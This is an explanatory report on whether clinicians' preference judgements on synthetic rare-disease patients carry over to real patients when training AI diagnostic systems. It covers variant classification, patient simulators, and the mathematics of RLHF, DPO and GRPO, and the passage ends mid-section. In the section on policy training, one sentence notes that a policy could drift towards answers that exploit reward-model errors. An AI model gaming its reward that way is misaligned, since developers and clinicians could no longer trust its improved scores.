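# Does clinician feedback on synthetic patients carry over to real patients in genetic diagnosis?

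## Genetic diagnosis, clinician feedback and the question of transfer

Genetic diagnosis is the search for a change in a person's DNA that explains their illness. Most of these diseases are rare. Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025) report in *An Agentic System for Rare Disease Diagnosis with Traceable Reasoning* that there are more than 7,000 rare diseases, about 80% of them genetic, and that patients wait over five years on average for a diagnosis. AI systems now help by taking in a patient's features, sometimes with DNA data, and returning a ranked list of likely diseases. Developers can improve such a system by asking clinicians to judge its answers and training it on the judgements. Real patients are few and their records are private, so developers have reason to collect these judgements on synthetic patients, which are cases that a program or language model generates from disease knowledge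 to fit a diagnosis chosen in advance. Whether the improvement carries over to real patients is an open question.

### From first symptoms to a confirmed diagnosis

An imagined three-year-old girl has had several seizures, walked late and speaks only a few words. Her paediatrician suspects a genetic cause and refers her to a clinical geneticist. *Artificial intelligence in clinical genetics* (Duong and Solomon, 2025) describes this as the traditional route. The geneticist examines her and records each clinical feature as an HPO term, a standard code from the Human Phenotype Ontology. "Seizure" is HP:0001250, and beneath it are narrower terms for particular kinds of seizure. The codes let a computer compare the girl's features with descriptions of known diseases, whatever words her doctors used.

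A laboratory then sequences her exome (the part of the genome that codes for proteins) or her whole genome, ideally with samples from both parents. Sequencing finds thousands to millions of variants, which are places where her DNA differs from a reference sequence. Nearly all are harmless. Software filters them to a table that people can read. OpenAI's *Using AI to help physicians diagnose rare genetic diseases affecting children* (2026) describes one such table, from a study of unsolved cases. The table listed each variant's rarity, its predicted effect on the protein, its entry in the public database ClinVar, and the quality of the signal in each available family member.

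DeepRare, a system built by Zhao and colleagues, was much more accurate when it had DNA data. In 168 cases from a Shanghai hospital, it ranked the right diagnosis first 39.9% of the time with HPO terms alone and 69.1% of the time with the exome as well. A synthetic patient described only by symptoms therefore lacks much of the information a geneticist would use.

Suppose the filter leaves a dozen variants, and one of them is in a gene with a known link to childhood epilepsy. The laboratory must then decide whether that variant causes disease. The usual rules come from *Standards and Guidelines for the Interpretation of Sequence Variants* (Richards, Aziz and colleagues, 2015), written on behalf of two American professional bodies, the ACMG and the AMP. They define 28 kinds of evidence and five classes: pathogenic, likely pathogenic, uncertain significance, likely benign and benign. "Likely"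 means more than 90% certainty, a cut-off that the committee called arbitrary, according to *Is ‘likely pathogenic’ really 90% likely?*. A variant with a 10% to 90% probability of being pathogenic is classed as uncertain.

Many laboratories now add up the evidence as points. *Genetic determinants of testicular sperm extraction outcomes*, a study of male infertility, used a version in which ten points or more make a variant pathogenic, six to nine likely pathogenic, and zero to five uncertain, while negative totals point towards benign. If the girl's variant is absent from population databases (one point) and software predicts that it damages the protein (one more), its total of two makes it uncertain. Suppose her parents' samples then show that neither of them carries it, so the variant is newly arisen. This new evidence can earn four points, which would raise the total to six and make the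 variant likely pathogenic.

Mighton, Abu-El-Haija and colleagues (2026) write in *Points to consider for the reporting of variants of uncertain significance* that roughly a third of multigene panel reports include at least one such variant, and that 75% to 95% of those that laboratories later reclassify move towards benign. It is therefore risky to reward an AI system for naming an uncertain variant as the cause, however convincing its explanation sounds.

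A diagnosis requires more than a pathogenic variant. The laboratory in *The genomic landscape of rare disorders in the Middle East* counted a variant as diagnostic only if the patient's features, the disease mechanism and the inheritance pattern all agreed. It issued an inconclusive report when it found only one altered copy of a gene that causes disease only when both copies fail. In the study OpenAI describes, a finding counted once experts had reviewed it, a certified laboratory had confirmed it and the clinical team had returned it to the family. For the girl, too, the process ends when the clinical team returns a confirmed finding to her family, several steps after an AI system produces its ranked list.

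The rules for judging variant evidence are also changing. ClinGen, a consortium that curates evidence on genes and variants, is piloting a draft fourth version that it does not yet allow for clinical use. Judgements that clinicians make under the current rules may need revisiting when the new version replaces them.

### Why real cases are scarce and synthetic ones attractive

Even a large hospital has very few patients with each of the seven thousand diseases. Of the more than four million variants in ClinVar, 78% come from a single laboratory each. Mighton and colleagues take this as a sign that most variants have turned up in only one person. The list of diseases also grows by some 260 to 280 rare genetic diseases a year. In the training data for *A specialized reasoning large language model for accelerating rare disease diagnosis* (Chen, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), real case reports covered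 just 3.5% of the diseases that affect fewer than one person in a million.

Even where cases exist, developers often cannot get access to them. In *SYNRARE*, Truong and Röttger (2026) name legal and privacy concerns as a significant barrier to using health records for rare disease. Zhao and colleagues had access to records from two Chinese hospitals, but for privacy reasons they processed them only with local models and so could not test the commercial systems they used elsewhere.

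OpenAI reports that roughly half of people with rare diseases still have no genetic diagnosis after extensive testing and specialist review. Their cases have no known answer to train on or score against. They are also presumably harder than the solved cases, so a collection of solved cases over-represents conditions that are easier to recognise. Records can also list patients as undiagnosed when they already have a diagnosis. The study that OpenAI describes led to diagnoses in 18 of 376 unsolved cases, but in seven of the 18, someone outside the research workflow had already made the diagnosis and it had not reached the record under review.

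Synthetic patients avoid much of this. A generator can produce thirty cases of a disease that a hospital sees once a decade, the right answer comes with each case, and clinicians in different countries can judge the same set without exchanging records. *Reward-Guided Generation Improves the Scientific Utility of Synthetic Biomedical Data* gives the same two reasons for using synthetic data in biomedical research generally, where privacy rules lock data into silos and researchers want to oversample rare groups. *Generative AI and Language Models in Human Genetics and Health* warns that generators can still leak patterns from real patients and miss unusual cases.

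Synthetic patients do not ease the shortage of experts. Catherine Brownstein of Boston Children's Hospital, who worked on the study of unsolved cases, calls time the bottleneck. A geneticist who spends an afternoon comparing answers about synthetic patients has less time for real ones, so the work is worthwhile only if the judgements carry over to real patients.

### What clinicians add to the training

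Reinforcement learning makes a system more likely to repeat actions that earn a high reward. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people supply the reward. The system writes two answers to the same case and a person picks the better one. Developers use many such choices to train a second model, the reward model, to predict which answer a person would pick. The reward model then scores the system's answers to new cases, and training adjusts the system's policy, the rule by which it turns a case into an answer, to favour answers that score well. Some newer methods, including direct preference optimisation (DPO), drop the reward model and adjust the policy directly from people's choices, as *Multimodal Integrated Knowledge Transfer to Large Language Models through Preference Optimization* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) explains.

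Using clinicians as judges makes each judgement better informed but much more expensive, and it matters which clinicians are chosen. The usual mathematics of RLHF assumes that all judges share one underlying preference, and *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) lists "whose preferences are being modeled" among the method's basic statistical problems. A laboratory geneticist may favour an answer that stays within the evidence, while a neurologist treating the patient may favour one that suggests a treatable disease to rule out this week. An average of their preferences may not represent either clinician's view.

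A diagnosis is also either right or wrong, whichever one a clinician prefers. Zhao and colleagues gave five physicians, each with at least ten years in rare disease, the HPO terms of 163 hospital cases. The physicians could use search engines, and on average they put the right diagnosis first 54.6% of the time. Physicians with that accuracy will sometimes prefer the wrong disease when they don't know the answer. The answer is known for a synthetic patient, so a program can check the name of the disease. Clinicians are more useful for judging whether the reasoning holds, whether the alternatives belong where they are ranked, and whether the proposed next test is sensible. These are also the hardest things to check on a real patient.

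### Knowledge, preference and benefit

"Does it carry over?" bundles together three questions that can have different answers.

One question is whether the system's knowledge carries over from synthetic cases to real patients. For example, if it learned that a certain pattern of seizures and developmental delay goes with a certain gene, it should recognise that pattern in a real child's record. Accuracy on real patients measures this fairly directly.

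Another question is whether the same clinicians, looking at real records, would still favour the kind of answer that training has made more common. Synthetic cases can be tidy, and a confident single diagnosis may well be the better answer to a tidy case. On a real record with half the tests missing, the same clinician might want three candidates and a request for the parents' samples. A system that had learned from tidy cases to give a single confident diagnosis would then give the wrong kind of answer for that patient.

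The last question is whether the patient benefits, through an earlier diagnosis, better treatment or fewer pointless tests. Measuring accuracy does not answer this. The study of unsolved cases produced confirmed diagnoses, but OpenAI says the researchers did not measure clinician effort, the workload from false positives or changes in care.

A system might improve on real patients only because the synthetic cases taught it facts about diseases, and not because of the clinicians' choices. Measuring what the choices add requires a comparison system trained on the same synthetic cases without the choices.

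### Measuring what carries over

Recall@1 is the share of cases in which the system ranks the right diagnosis first, and Recall@5 the share in which the right diagnosis appears among the first five. Retained gain compares two improvements: the improvement on real patients divided by the improvement on the type of case used in development, both in percentage points. An invented example, with 200 synthetic and 200 real patients:

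| | Before training | After training | Gain (points) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Recall@1, synthetic patients | 40% | 60% | 20 |
| Recall@1, real patients | 20% | 25% | 5 |
| Recall@5, synthetic patients | 60% | 75% | 15 |
| Recall@5, real patients | 35% | 41% | 6 |

The retained gain is 0.25 (5/20) for Recall@1 and 0.4 (6/15) for Recall@5. A value of 1 would mean that the whole improvement carried over to real patients, 0 would mean that none of it did, and a negative value would mean that training made the system worse on real patients.

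The ratio needs careful interpretation. In the example, ten more real patients have the right diagnosis in first place after training. Suppose training corrected the first-place diagnosis for 20 patients and made it wrong for 10. Chance alone would produce a split at least that uneven about one time in ten, so even with 200 real patients, it would be doubtful that any improvement carried over. Recall also counts every miss equally, whether or not the missing disease is treatable.

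### How direct the evidence is

As of December 2026, no published study appears to have collected clinicians' preferences on synthetic patients with genetic disease, trained a system on those preferences, and tested it on real patients against proper controls. The available evidence comes from studies that each lack at least one of these steps.

Preference training has been tried in genetic diagnosis using preferences generated by software. Wang and colleagues used a model trained on facial photographs and clinical text to pick ten likely and ten unlikely diseases per case, then trained a small language model to favour the likely ones. On 386 test cases, the share with the right disease in the top ten rose from 5% to 53%. On notes generated from standardised patient profiles, the share was 67% for diseases that had appeared in training and 10% for those that had not. The same base model with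 a reference lookup reached 24% on the unseen diseases. The 10% result is a warning about transfer, even without the move to real records. Chen and colleagues also used a program to choose the preferred answers, selecting those that reached the correct diagnosis.

Other projects use clinicians differently. In *Advancing Clinical Genomic Analysis with a Skill-Centred Agent* (2026), eleven clinical-genomics professionals used an AI agent called ClinGeX for a month and gave feedback on 96 analyses, apparently to evaluate the agent rather than train it. *A Specialized Large Language Model for Clinical Reasoning and Diagnosis* (2025) describes training material that clinicians had validated, which gives a model examples to imitate but not a clinician's choice between two of its own answers. In *Rare Disease Differential Diagnosis with Large Language Models at Scale* (2025), experts rated the simulated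 chats themselves for accuracy. *Large language models as synthetic clinical experts to inform longitudinal rare-disease modeling* (2026) replaces the clinician with a language model and cautions that any systematic error in that model becomes part of the training objective.

Reinforcement learning has also been applied to invented cases. *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Turn Clinical Agents* (2026) uses synthetic environments in which fixed rules supply the labels, and explicitly makes no claim about clinical efficacy. The meaning of "synthetic" varies between papers, though. *TrustMed-RL* (2026) uses the word for cases that a language model rewrote from published reports of real patients, rather than cases generated from disease knowledge.

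Two studies come closer. In *Teaching agentic AI to generalize expert diagnostic reasoning in rare diseases*, Nguyen, Gray and colleagues (2026) let clinicians decide on changes to a system's written instructions and tested the result on real patients, but used no synthetic ones. The second study, *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, is outside genetics. It reports a randomised trial of PreA, a chatbot that eases referral from primary care to specialists. PreA's developers had a language model write 600 patient profiles based on real cases, and five clinicians checked that the profiles were plausible. The developers then refined the chatbot on 300 of them. This study comes closest to covering the full route from synthetic patients to real ones, but referral is a very different task from genetic diagnosis.

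## How synthetic patients are made and how they differ from real ones

Developers make synthetic patients for genetic diagnosis in three main ways. They sample features from a catalogue of diseases, insert a known disease variant into a healthy person's genome, or have a language model write a clinical story around sampled features. All three methods can only reproduce forms of a disease that somebody has already described.

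### Simulating a list of features

*A new method to measure the semantic similarity from query phenotypic abnormalities* describes one simple way to make synthetic patients, using 44 syndromes whose feature frequencies are known. The program picks a syndrome and draws a random number between 0 and 100 for each feature. If 60% of patients with the syndrome have a feature, the synthetic patient gets it when the number is below 60. The researchers made 25 patients per syndrome this way, then made noisier sets by adding unrelated features, replacing precise terms with vaguer ones, or both.

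Alsentzer, Finlayson and colleagues (2023), in *Simulation of undiagnosed patients with novel genetic conditions*, built a far more elaborate simulator. Its patients became training data for SHEPHERD, the diagnostic system in Zitnik Lab's *Few Shot Learning for Phenotype-Driven Diagnosis of Patients with Rare Genetic Diseases*. The simulator builds each patient in six steps:

1. Pick a disease from Orphanet, a rare-disease database, and add its causal gene and a suitable age range.
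2. Go through the disease's listed features and mark each as present or absent, with a probability that matches its frequency in real patients.
3. Drop some of them. Each present feature has a 70% chance of disappearing, and each absent one a 20% chance.
4. Blur some of the rest. With a 15% chance, a precise term such as "arachnodactyly" becomes a broader one such as "long fingers".
5. Add unrelated features, drawn according to how common they are at that age in a large database of insurance claims.
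6. Add misleading candidate genes, about 13 per patient on average.

A third of the misleading genes in simulated cases cause diseases that resemble the patient's true disease. For example, Wolfram syndrome and Alström syndrome share five features, so the Alström gene is a plausible candidate in a patient with Wolfram syndrome. The simulator gives the patient some of the shared features, then adds evidence against the similar disease, such as the absence of a feature that disease nearly always causes. The simulated case therefore contains the evidence needed to rule out the similar disease, but a real record may not. Other misleading genes are active in the same tissues as the causal gene, or are ones that software often flags by mistake.

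The misleading genes also account for most of the difficulty, at least for one standard ranking program. With clean features and randomly chosen rival genes, the program ranked the causal gene at position 1.86 on average. Dropping, blurring and adding features worsened the average only to 1.96. The misleading genes and their accompanying features worsened it to 2.57, and the full procedure to 2.94.

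### Planting a variant in a healthy genome

The simulator above produces a list of genes without any variants. To include variants, developers take a healthy volunteer's DNA file and add a disease-causing variant to it. The volunteers usually come from the 1000 Genomes Project, a public collection. *MmisAT and MmisP*, which presents software for mitochondrial disease, did this with exomes from two groups of healthy people, one of 170 and one of 29.

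The developers of GeneT, a language model that narrows down a patient's variants, built whole genomes in the same way. They made 200 from each of three databases of known variants and diseases. Nearly 400 variants per genome remained after the initial filtering, and the model had to find the planted one among them. The other variants came from a real person, which makes this background more realistic than a simulated one.

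The symptoms are the weaker part of a synthetic patient. For one of GeneT's three sets, the developers took the clinical description from OMIM, a catalogue of genetic diseases, and paired it with a variant in the same gene from ClinVar, so the two need not have come from the same person. Alsentzer and colleagues criticise earlier simulators for separating symptoms from variants in this way. A real patient can carry a harmful-looking variant unrelated to the illness, or have symptoms that fit the causal gene badly. Planting a variant and adding a matching description reproduces neither problem.

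A planted variant is also usually one already known to cause disease, because someone had to establish that before it could enter the database. GeneT's developers reduced this problem in two of their sets by excluding variants listed in ClinVar, so that looking a variant up there would not reveal the answer. But the evidence for the remaining variants was still strong enough for another database to include them, whereas the imagined girl's variant in the previous section was uncertain at first.

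### Writing a clinical story

Real notes are written in prose, so Chen and colleagues wanted prose to train RaDaR, their diagnostic language model. They too began with Orphanet, which labels features with terms such as "frequent" and "very frequent". For each patient, a program picked up to three of the most common features as anchors and made a weighted random choice about whether to include each of the others. It then replaced up to three features with broader terms and swapped in a few confusing features from diseases that overlap with the target. Finally, it shortened long lists. A list of 20 or more features could lose half of them, while a list of fewer than ten lost none.

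GPT-4o, a language model from OpenAI, then wrote the case in two rounds. In the first, it received the features without the name of the disease, so that it would not simply reproduce the textbook description. In the second, it received the name and corrected anything implausible. This is a sensible compromise between variety and accuracy, although the second round could bring the case closer to the textbook description again. The team made 30 feature sets per disease and ended up with 104,666 synthetic cases.

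The anchors are probably the least realistic part of the recipe. They are exempt from the thinning, so whenever Orphanet lists common features for a disease, the synthetic patient has some of them. The instructions to GPT-4o also emphasized the anchors. Patients who lack the hallmark features of their disease are hard to diagnose, and they will be rare among these synthetic patients. The recipe also does not sample variants.

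### From simulated cases to raw records

Published cases describe real people, although they can look much like synthetic ones because both often consist of a short list of HPO terms and a diagnosis. Danis, Bamshad and colleagues (2024), in *A corpus of GA4GH phenopackets*, present the Phenopacket Store, which describes 6,668 people with 475 diseases. Curators took these cases from 959 publications and put them into a standard computer format, the phenopacket. Robinson, Ravanmehr and colleagues (2020), in *Interpretable Clinical Genomics with a Likelihood Ratio Paradigm*, tested a diagnostic program called LIRICAL on 384 case reports and separately used simulations to test how well it handled noise. RareArena, which supplied RaDaR's other training cases, also consists of published reports. It has 49,760 cases that stop before any diagnostic test and 22,901 that stop just before the final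 diagnosis.

Some projects take real patients from published cases but create the wording or the course of the consultation artificially. *Integrating Chain-of-Thought and Retrieval Augmented Generation Enhances Rare Disease Diagnosis* (2025) uses clinical notes derived from phenopackets, and *Systematic benchmarking demonstrates large language models have not reached the diagnostic accuracy* (2026) generates a prompt from each of 5,213 published cases. *TrustMed-RL* turns RareArena cases into simulated consultations of 20 to 30 decisions, in which the AI system has to request each finding.

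Hospital records vary in quality. The Undiagnosed Diseases Network (UDN), a US programme for patients still undiagnosed after standard work-up, documents its patients unusually thoroughly, while ordinary notes are rougher. *Integrating Chain-of-Thought and Retrieval Augmented Generation Enhances Rare Disease Diagnosis* also includes 868 cases from the Arcus collection, which it describes as noisy and free-form. *RareBench* (2024) separates 1,650 cases from Peking Union Medical College Hospital from its public, feature-coded cases.

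| Material | What is real about it | Examples |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Synthetic patient | The medical knowledge behind it and, in a spiked genome, the background DNA | The simulator of Alsentzer and colleagues, GeneT's test genomes, RaDaR's stories |
| Reworked published case | The patient and the findings | Notes made from phenopackets, consultations in *TrustMed-RL* |
| Published case | The patient, as an author or curator chose to present them | Phenopacket Store, LIRICAL's case reports, RareArena |
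| Research record | The patient and an unusually full work-up | UDN |
| Raw clinical record | The patient and the record, with its gaps and errors | Arcus notes, Peking Union records |

Cases higher up the table are not always simpler. People in the Phenopacket Store have an average of 8.2 recorded features, while patients from the simulator have 18.4. Published cases are tidy partly because they omit so much. Danis and colleagues left out treatments, measurements and the diagnoses doctors considered before genetic testing, because publications rarely describe them in enough detail. A clinician can hardly judge whether an AI system proposed the right next test if the case does not show the earlier tests.

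Even raw records need some editing before they can be used as a test. Chen and colleagues cut each hospital record just before the first mention of the diagnosis. For its training data, *A Specialized Large Language Model for Clinical Reasoning and Diagnosis* used only hospital records with a diagnosis stated in the discharge summary and confirmed by a clinician. Such a rule keeps errors out, but it also excludes every patient whose doctors were still unsure of the diagnosis.

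### One disease, two patients

Suppose the three-year-old with seizures has a disease for which the catalogue lists six features. The table below compares an invented synthetic patient with a plausible record of the girl. The synthetic patient comes from a simulator like that of Alsentzer and colleagues, but set to drop fewer features. At the original setting, a patient with this disease would keep only 1.3 of the six features on average. RaDaR's method drops no features from a list this short.

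| Listed feature (share of patients) | Synthetic patient, aged three | The girl's record, aged three |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Seizures (100%) | Seizures | "Three fits since March, two with fever" |
| Late walking (90%) | Motor delay (blurred) | "Walked at 22 months" |
| Little or no speech (80%) | Absent speech | "About ten words, brother also a late talker" |
| Low muscle tone (70%) | Low muscle tone | Not mentioned |
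| Unsteady gait (60%) | Dropped | Not mentioned |
| Curved spine (40%) | Curved spine | Has not developed yet |
| Features outside the list | Eczema | Hearing loss from fluid in the ears |
| DNA | The causal gene and 13 others | A variant of uncertain significance, parents not yet tested |

Both patients' records have gaps, but for different reasons. The simulator drops each feature independently of the others. The girl's muscle tone and gait are both missing because she was asleep on her father's shoulder during the appointment. A doctor who knows this can ask to see her again. The synthetic patient's missing gait has no clinical explanation, and there is no patient to re-examine.

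The simulator chooses the patient's age and the features of the disease separately, so it can give a toddler a feature that normally takes years to appear, such as a curved spine. Fixing this would require data on the usual age of onset for each feature, which is scarce. In the Phenopacket Store, only 4.3% of the recorded features include an age of onset.

A clinician can easily disregard eczema in a child with seizures. Hearing loss is harder to disregard because it could explain why the girl speaks so little, and a careful clinician would want it treated before counting her speech as evidence for a genetic disease. The simulator could also have drawn hearing loss as its unrelated feature, but it would not have connected the hearing loss with her speech.

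The DNA rows differ most. The synthetic patient's list definitely includes the right gene, but the girl's only variant may turn out to be harmless.

### What the measurements show

Alsentzer and colleagues made the most detailed comparison of synthetic and real patients. They began with 248 diagnosed UDN patients, but only 121 had a disease that the simulator could model, so about half had no synthetic counterpart. For each of the 121, they selected 20 synthetic patients with the same disease.

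Synthetic and real patients had similar average numbers of candidate genes (13.9 and 13.1) and present features (21.6 and 24.1). This is weak evidence of realism, since the researchers had set the simulator to match the UDN averages. They also found that real patients resembled synthetic patients with the same disease more than they resembled real patients with other diseases. This is a weak test, because patients with the same disease should look more alike than patients with unrelated ones.

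In a stricter test, a program distinguished synthetic patients from real ones with 94.9% accuracy, mostly by using rare terms that appeared in one group and almost never in the other. The researchers attribute this to quirks in how UDN staff choose terms and don't consider the difference clinically meaningful. However, with 20 synthetic patients for every real one, a program that always answered "synthetic" would be right 95.2% of the time, so the result is informative only if the test used a more even mix.

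The researchers also ran nine gene-ranking methods on both groups. Performance was similar except on the easiest cases, in which both the disease and its gene were already known. Those cases make up 85% of the synthetic patients. Some of the harder categories contain very few real patients (one has five), so the similar performance there could be partly due to chance.

To imitate undiscovered diseases, the researchers froze the simulator's reference knowledge at early 2015 and counted any disease found later as new. By that definition, about 3% of the synthetic patients had a new disease, compared with 34% of UDN patients. The UDN takes on unusually puzzling cases, so the share in an ordinary clinic would presumably be somewhere in between.

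In a larger group of 465 diagnosed UDN patients, on average only 28% of a patient's recorded features had any known association with the causal gene. RaDaR takes nearly every feature from the disease's catalogue entry, so it is unlikely to produce many patients like these.

Reducing a record to features also loses information. RaDaR's accuracy on Peking Union records fell from 66.9% with the full text to 35.1% with HPO terms alone. Some of that drop may come from software extracting the terms badly, which is a problem that comes with using real records.

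### What simulators leave out

Some patients have two genetic diseases at once, but the simulator of Alsentzer and colleagues gives each patient only one causal gene. Sixteen of the 465 UDN patients had two or three causal genes, and their features would be a mix that no single catalogue entry describes. The published cases in the Phenopacket Store don't fill this gap, because each person there has exactly one disease. The simulator also leaves out the patient's sex, which matters for diseases caused by genes on the X chromosome.

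Chen and colleagues could not cover nearly 2,000 rare diseases in training because nobody has catalogued their features. Freezing knowledge at 2015 is a clever way to imitate undiscovered genes, but it can only use genes discovered since then, and those still undiscovered may well be harder to find.

Uneven documentation is hard to imitate because records can go wrong in so many ways. *PheNominal* gives a constructed example in which three small copying errors, such as "lim" for "limb", caused software to miss several features, and the correct gene fell from rank 3 to rank 127. *MediSim* (Theodorou, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) describes larger gaps, such as visits that disappear when a patient changes clinic and whole types of data held by another provider. Its generator learns from real records, so it can pick up patterns that nobody programmed, but it needs more records than rare diseases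 can supply. Even the better feature simulators don't solve this problem, because they match the UDN, and most patients worldwide have much thinner records.

Patients' own descriptions are even further from the catalogue. Two questionnaires, GenomeConnect and Phenotypr, collect patients' features in plain language and convert the answers into HPO terms. In simulations where every patient answered perfectly, the resulting profiles matched the right diseases very well, scoring 0.991 and 0.954 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. These scores are upper limits because they assume perfect answers. A mother's description of her daughter as "floppy" or "a bit behind" could match several HPO terms or none.

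Alsentzer and colleagues acknowledge that the genetics literature over-represents people of European descent and the diseases that affect them, and a simulator built on that literature does the same. Spiked genomes could reduce this bias in the background DNA, and Danis and colleagues recommend choosing genomes that represent the population being tested. But the planted variants would still come from the populations researchers have studied most.

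Lastly, every synthetic patient has a named rare genetic disease, whereas many people who come to a genetics clinic have something else or a disease that nobody can identify. *RareBench* partly accounts for this by including 467 hospital patients with common diseases, chosen because their symptoms resemble those of rare ones. *A visual and curatorial approach to clinical variant prioritization* looked at 245 people referred for exome sequencing. Only 51 received a molecular diagnosis, and they tended to have more recorded features than the other 194 and to more closely resemble the diseases in the OMIM catalogue. A generator that works from a catalogue will mostly produce patients like the 51 who were diagnosed.

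## How clinicians' judgements become a training signal, and what they reward

Suppose a system writes two answers about a synthetic three-year-old with seizures, and a geneticist prefers one. The mathematics that turns many such choices into a training signal comes from general work on language models and is the same for synthetic and real patients.

### From a choice to a score

Most methods start from the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model from 1952. It assumes that every answer has a hidden score, its reward, and that the chance of a clinician preferring one answer to another depends only on the gap between their rewards:

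P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(x, A) − r(x, B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Here x is the case, r(x, A) is the reward for answer A in that case, and σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. A gap of zero between the two answers' rewards means the clinician is equally likely to choose either. If she prefers A 75% of the time, the odds are three to one and the gap is ln 3, or about 1.10. If she prefers A 90% of the time, the gap is ln 9, or about 2.20.

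The statistical survey *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* points out that choices between answers can reveal only differences in reward, because adding ten points to every answer's reward leaves the gaps unchanged. When a clinician picks the better of two bad answers, the choice therefore doesn't show that both are bad.

The reward model is usually a language model whose last layer outputs a single number. Developers show it pairs of answers and adjust it to reduce this loss:

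loss = −log σ(r(x, chosen) − r(x, rejected))

If the reward model scores both answers equally, the loss is 0.69. It falls to 0.29 if the chosen answer scores 1.10 higher, and rises to 1.39 if it scores 1.10 lower. If three out of four geneticists chose A, the average loss is lowest (0.56) when A scores 1.10 higher. If A scores 3 higher, the average loss is 0.80, which is worse than the 0.69 from scoring the answers equally. With enough pairs, then, the gap between the scores reflects how divided the clinicians were as well as which answer most of them chose. Nathan Lambert's textbook, also called *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, advises going through the pairs only once, because repeated passes fit the model too closely to them.

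Other things being equal, the information in a comparison is proportional to p(1 − p), where p is the chance that answer A wins. This product is 0.25 when the answers are evenly matched and about 0.05 when A wins 95% of the time. Geneticists have little time, so it makes sense to show them closely matched answers. The survey also describes models that multiply the reward gap between answers by a reliability factor for each judge. With a true gap of 1.10, a judge with a factor of 1 picks the better answer 75% of the time, while a judge with a factor of 0.2 does so only 55% of the time. Reliability can also vary with the type of question, which seems likely in genetics, where a judge may know epilepsy well but know little about skeletal disease.

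The reward model's single score combines several qualities. *PrivMedChat* (2026), on training medical chatbots, lists safety, correctness, empathy and appropriate escalation among the things a clinical reward model approximates. If one geneticist prefers answer A because it names the right gene and another prefers it because it is kinder to the parents, their choices look identical in the training data.

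### From a score to a changed system

The next step is to change the policy so that its answers earn more reward, without letting it move too far from the starting model. Developers maximise

average of r(x, y) − τ × KL(π ‖ π₀)

where π is the policy in training, π₀ is the starting model and y is an answer that π writes to case x. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the two models differ in the probabilities they give to answers. It is zero if they are identical. The number τ sets the price of drifting. Without this penalty, the policy could move towards answers that exploit errors in the reward model, a problem the next section takes up.

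The policy that maximises this objective multiplies the starting probability of each answer by e^(r/τ), then rescales so that the probabilities add up to one. Suppose the starting model writes A and B equally often, and A's reward is 1.10 higher than B's. With τ at 1, the trained policy writes A 75% of the time, which matches the share of clinicians who preferred A. It writes A 63% of the time with τ at 2, and 90% with τ at 0.5. With τ at 0.1 it almost never writes B, although a quarter of the clinicians preferred B. The result also depends on the starting model. If that model wrote A only 10% of the time, the trained policy with τ at 1 would still write A only 25% of the time.

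Developers have often used an algorithm called proximal policy optimisation for this step. It samples answers, scores them with the reward model and updates the policy in small, limited steps. DPO, the method that drops the reward model, uses some algebra instead. Rearranging the formula for the best policy gives the reward of an answer as τ × log(π/π₀), plus a term that is the same for every answer to that case. The Bradley–Terry model only uses gaps, so the shared term cancels, which leaves a loss that contains no separate reward:

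loss = −log σ(β × [log(π(A | x) / π₀(A | x)) − log(π(B | x) / π₀(B | x))])

A is the chosen answer, B is the rejected one, π(A | x) is the probability that the policy writes A when given case x, and β has the same role as τ. The policy therefore serves as its own reward model. With β at 0.3, the policy must raise the odds of A against B about 39-fold to fit a 75% preference.

DPO is simpler and takes less compute, but it can go wrong quickly. The loss depends only on the gap, so it can fall while the chosen answer becomes less likely, as long as the rejected answer's probability falls by a larger factor. Liu, Long and colleagues (2026), in *The Alignment Paradox of Medical Large Language Models in Infertility Care*, used DPO with β at 0.3 to train a model on treatment decisions. The model chose the right treatment strategy 75% of the time after one pass through the pairs, 12% after two passes,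 and 9.4% after a longer run.

### Rewards that need no choice by a clinician

When developers know the right answer, a program can supply the reward. They often combine such rewards with group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). The system writes several answers to the same case, the program scores each one, and training compares each score with the group's:

advantage = (reward − group average) / group standard deviation

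Suppose the system writes five answers about a synthetic patient and two of them name the right disease. With a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the average is 0.4 and the standard deviation is 0.49. Subtracting the average from each reward and dividing by the standard deviation gives each right answer an advantage of +1.22 and each wrong one −0.82, so training makes the right answers more likely. If all five are right or all five are wrong, every advantage is zero and the system learns nothing from that case. GRPO also works with scores from a reward model, so a system trained with it may be learning from correctness or from preference.

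In Lambert's account, training on preferences mostly shapes style and other qualities that are hard to specify, with a smaller gain in ability. Training on checkable answers improves performance on tasks that have them. A developer who wants a system to find the right gene more often should therefore probably start by training it with a program that checks its answers.

Another way to avoid asking clinicians is to take the preferences from a second model. Wang and colleagues, at the Children's Hospital of Philadelphia, used the ten likely and ten unlikely diseases that their face-and-text model had picked for each case. They put the true diagnosis at the top of the likely list if it was not already there. They then trained a text-only model with ORPO, a method related to DPO that trains a model to imitate the preferred answer and makes the rejected one less likely.

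Results on the main test depended on the training method. Imitation alone reached 37.5%, imitation followed by DPO reached 38.5%, and ORPO reached the 53% reported earlier. The preferences can also contain information that the text lacks. In one example, the model trained by imitation misdiagnosed a patient with Cornelia de Lange syndrome as having hypertrichosis, a condition of excess hair, probably because the notes mentioned excess hair. The face model had learned what the syndrome looks like, and training on its preferences corrected the ranking. A clinician reading only the text might not have been able to provide that correction.

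But the text model was also limited by its teacher. It scored 10% on diseases absent from its training, down from 20% before any of this training. Of the 396 unseen diseases, 377 had never appeared in either list. Wang and colleagues suggest that training mainly made the model favour the diseases on the lists. A project that uses synthetic patients could avoid some of this by generating cases of many more diseases. It would still have to decide who judges the reasoning, because lists of disease names contain no reasoning.

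### What infertility specialists preferred

Liu and colleagues conducted one of the few studies of how specialists judge a system trained on checkable answers. They used 8,201 patient records from one hospital in Chengdu, China. The model had to use each record to determine the type of infertility, initial diagnosis, treatment strategy, drug regimen for stimulating the ovaries and starting dose.

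The researchers first trained the model to imitate worked examples. The decisions in these examples came from patients' charts, and GPT-4o wrote the reasoning, following six cases that physicians had prepared. The researchers then trained the model further with GRPO, rewarding it for matching the chart and giving no credit for its reasoning. The right regimen and the right strategy each added 0.3 to the reward, and the right type and the right dose each added 0.2, with half marks for a dose that was 26 to 50 units off. For example, an answer with the right type and strategy, the wrong regimen and a dose 40 units off would score 0.6.

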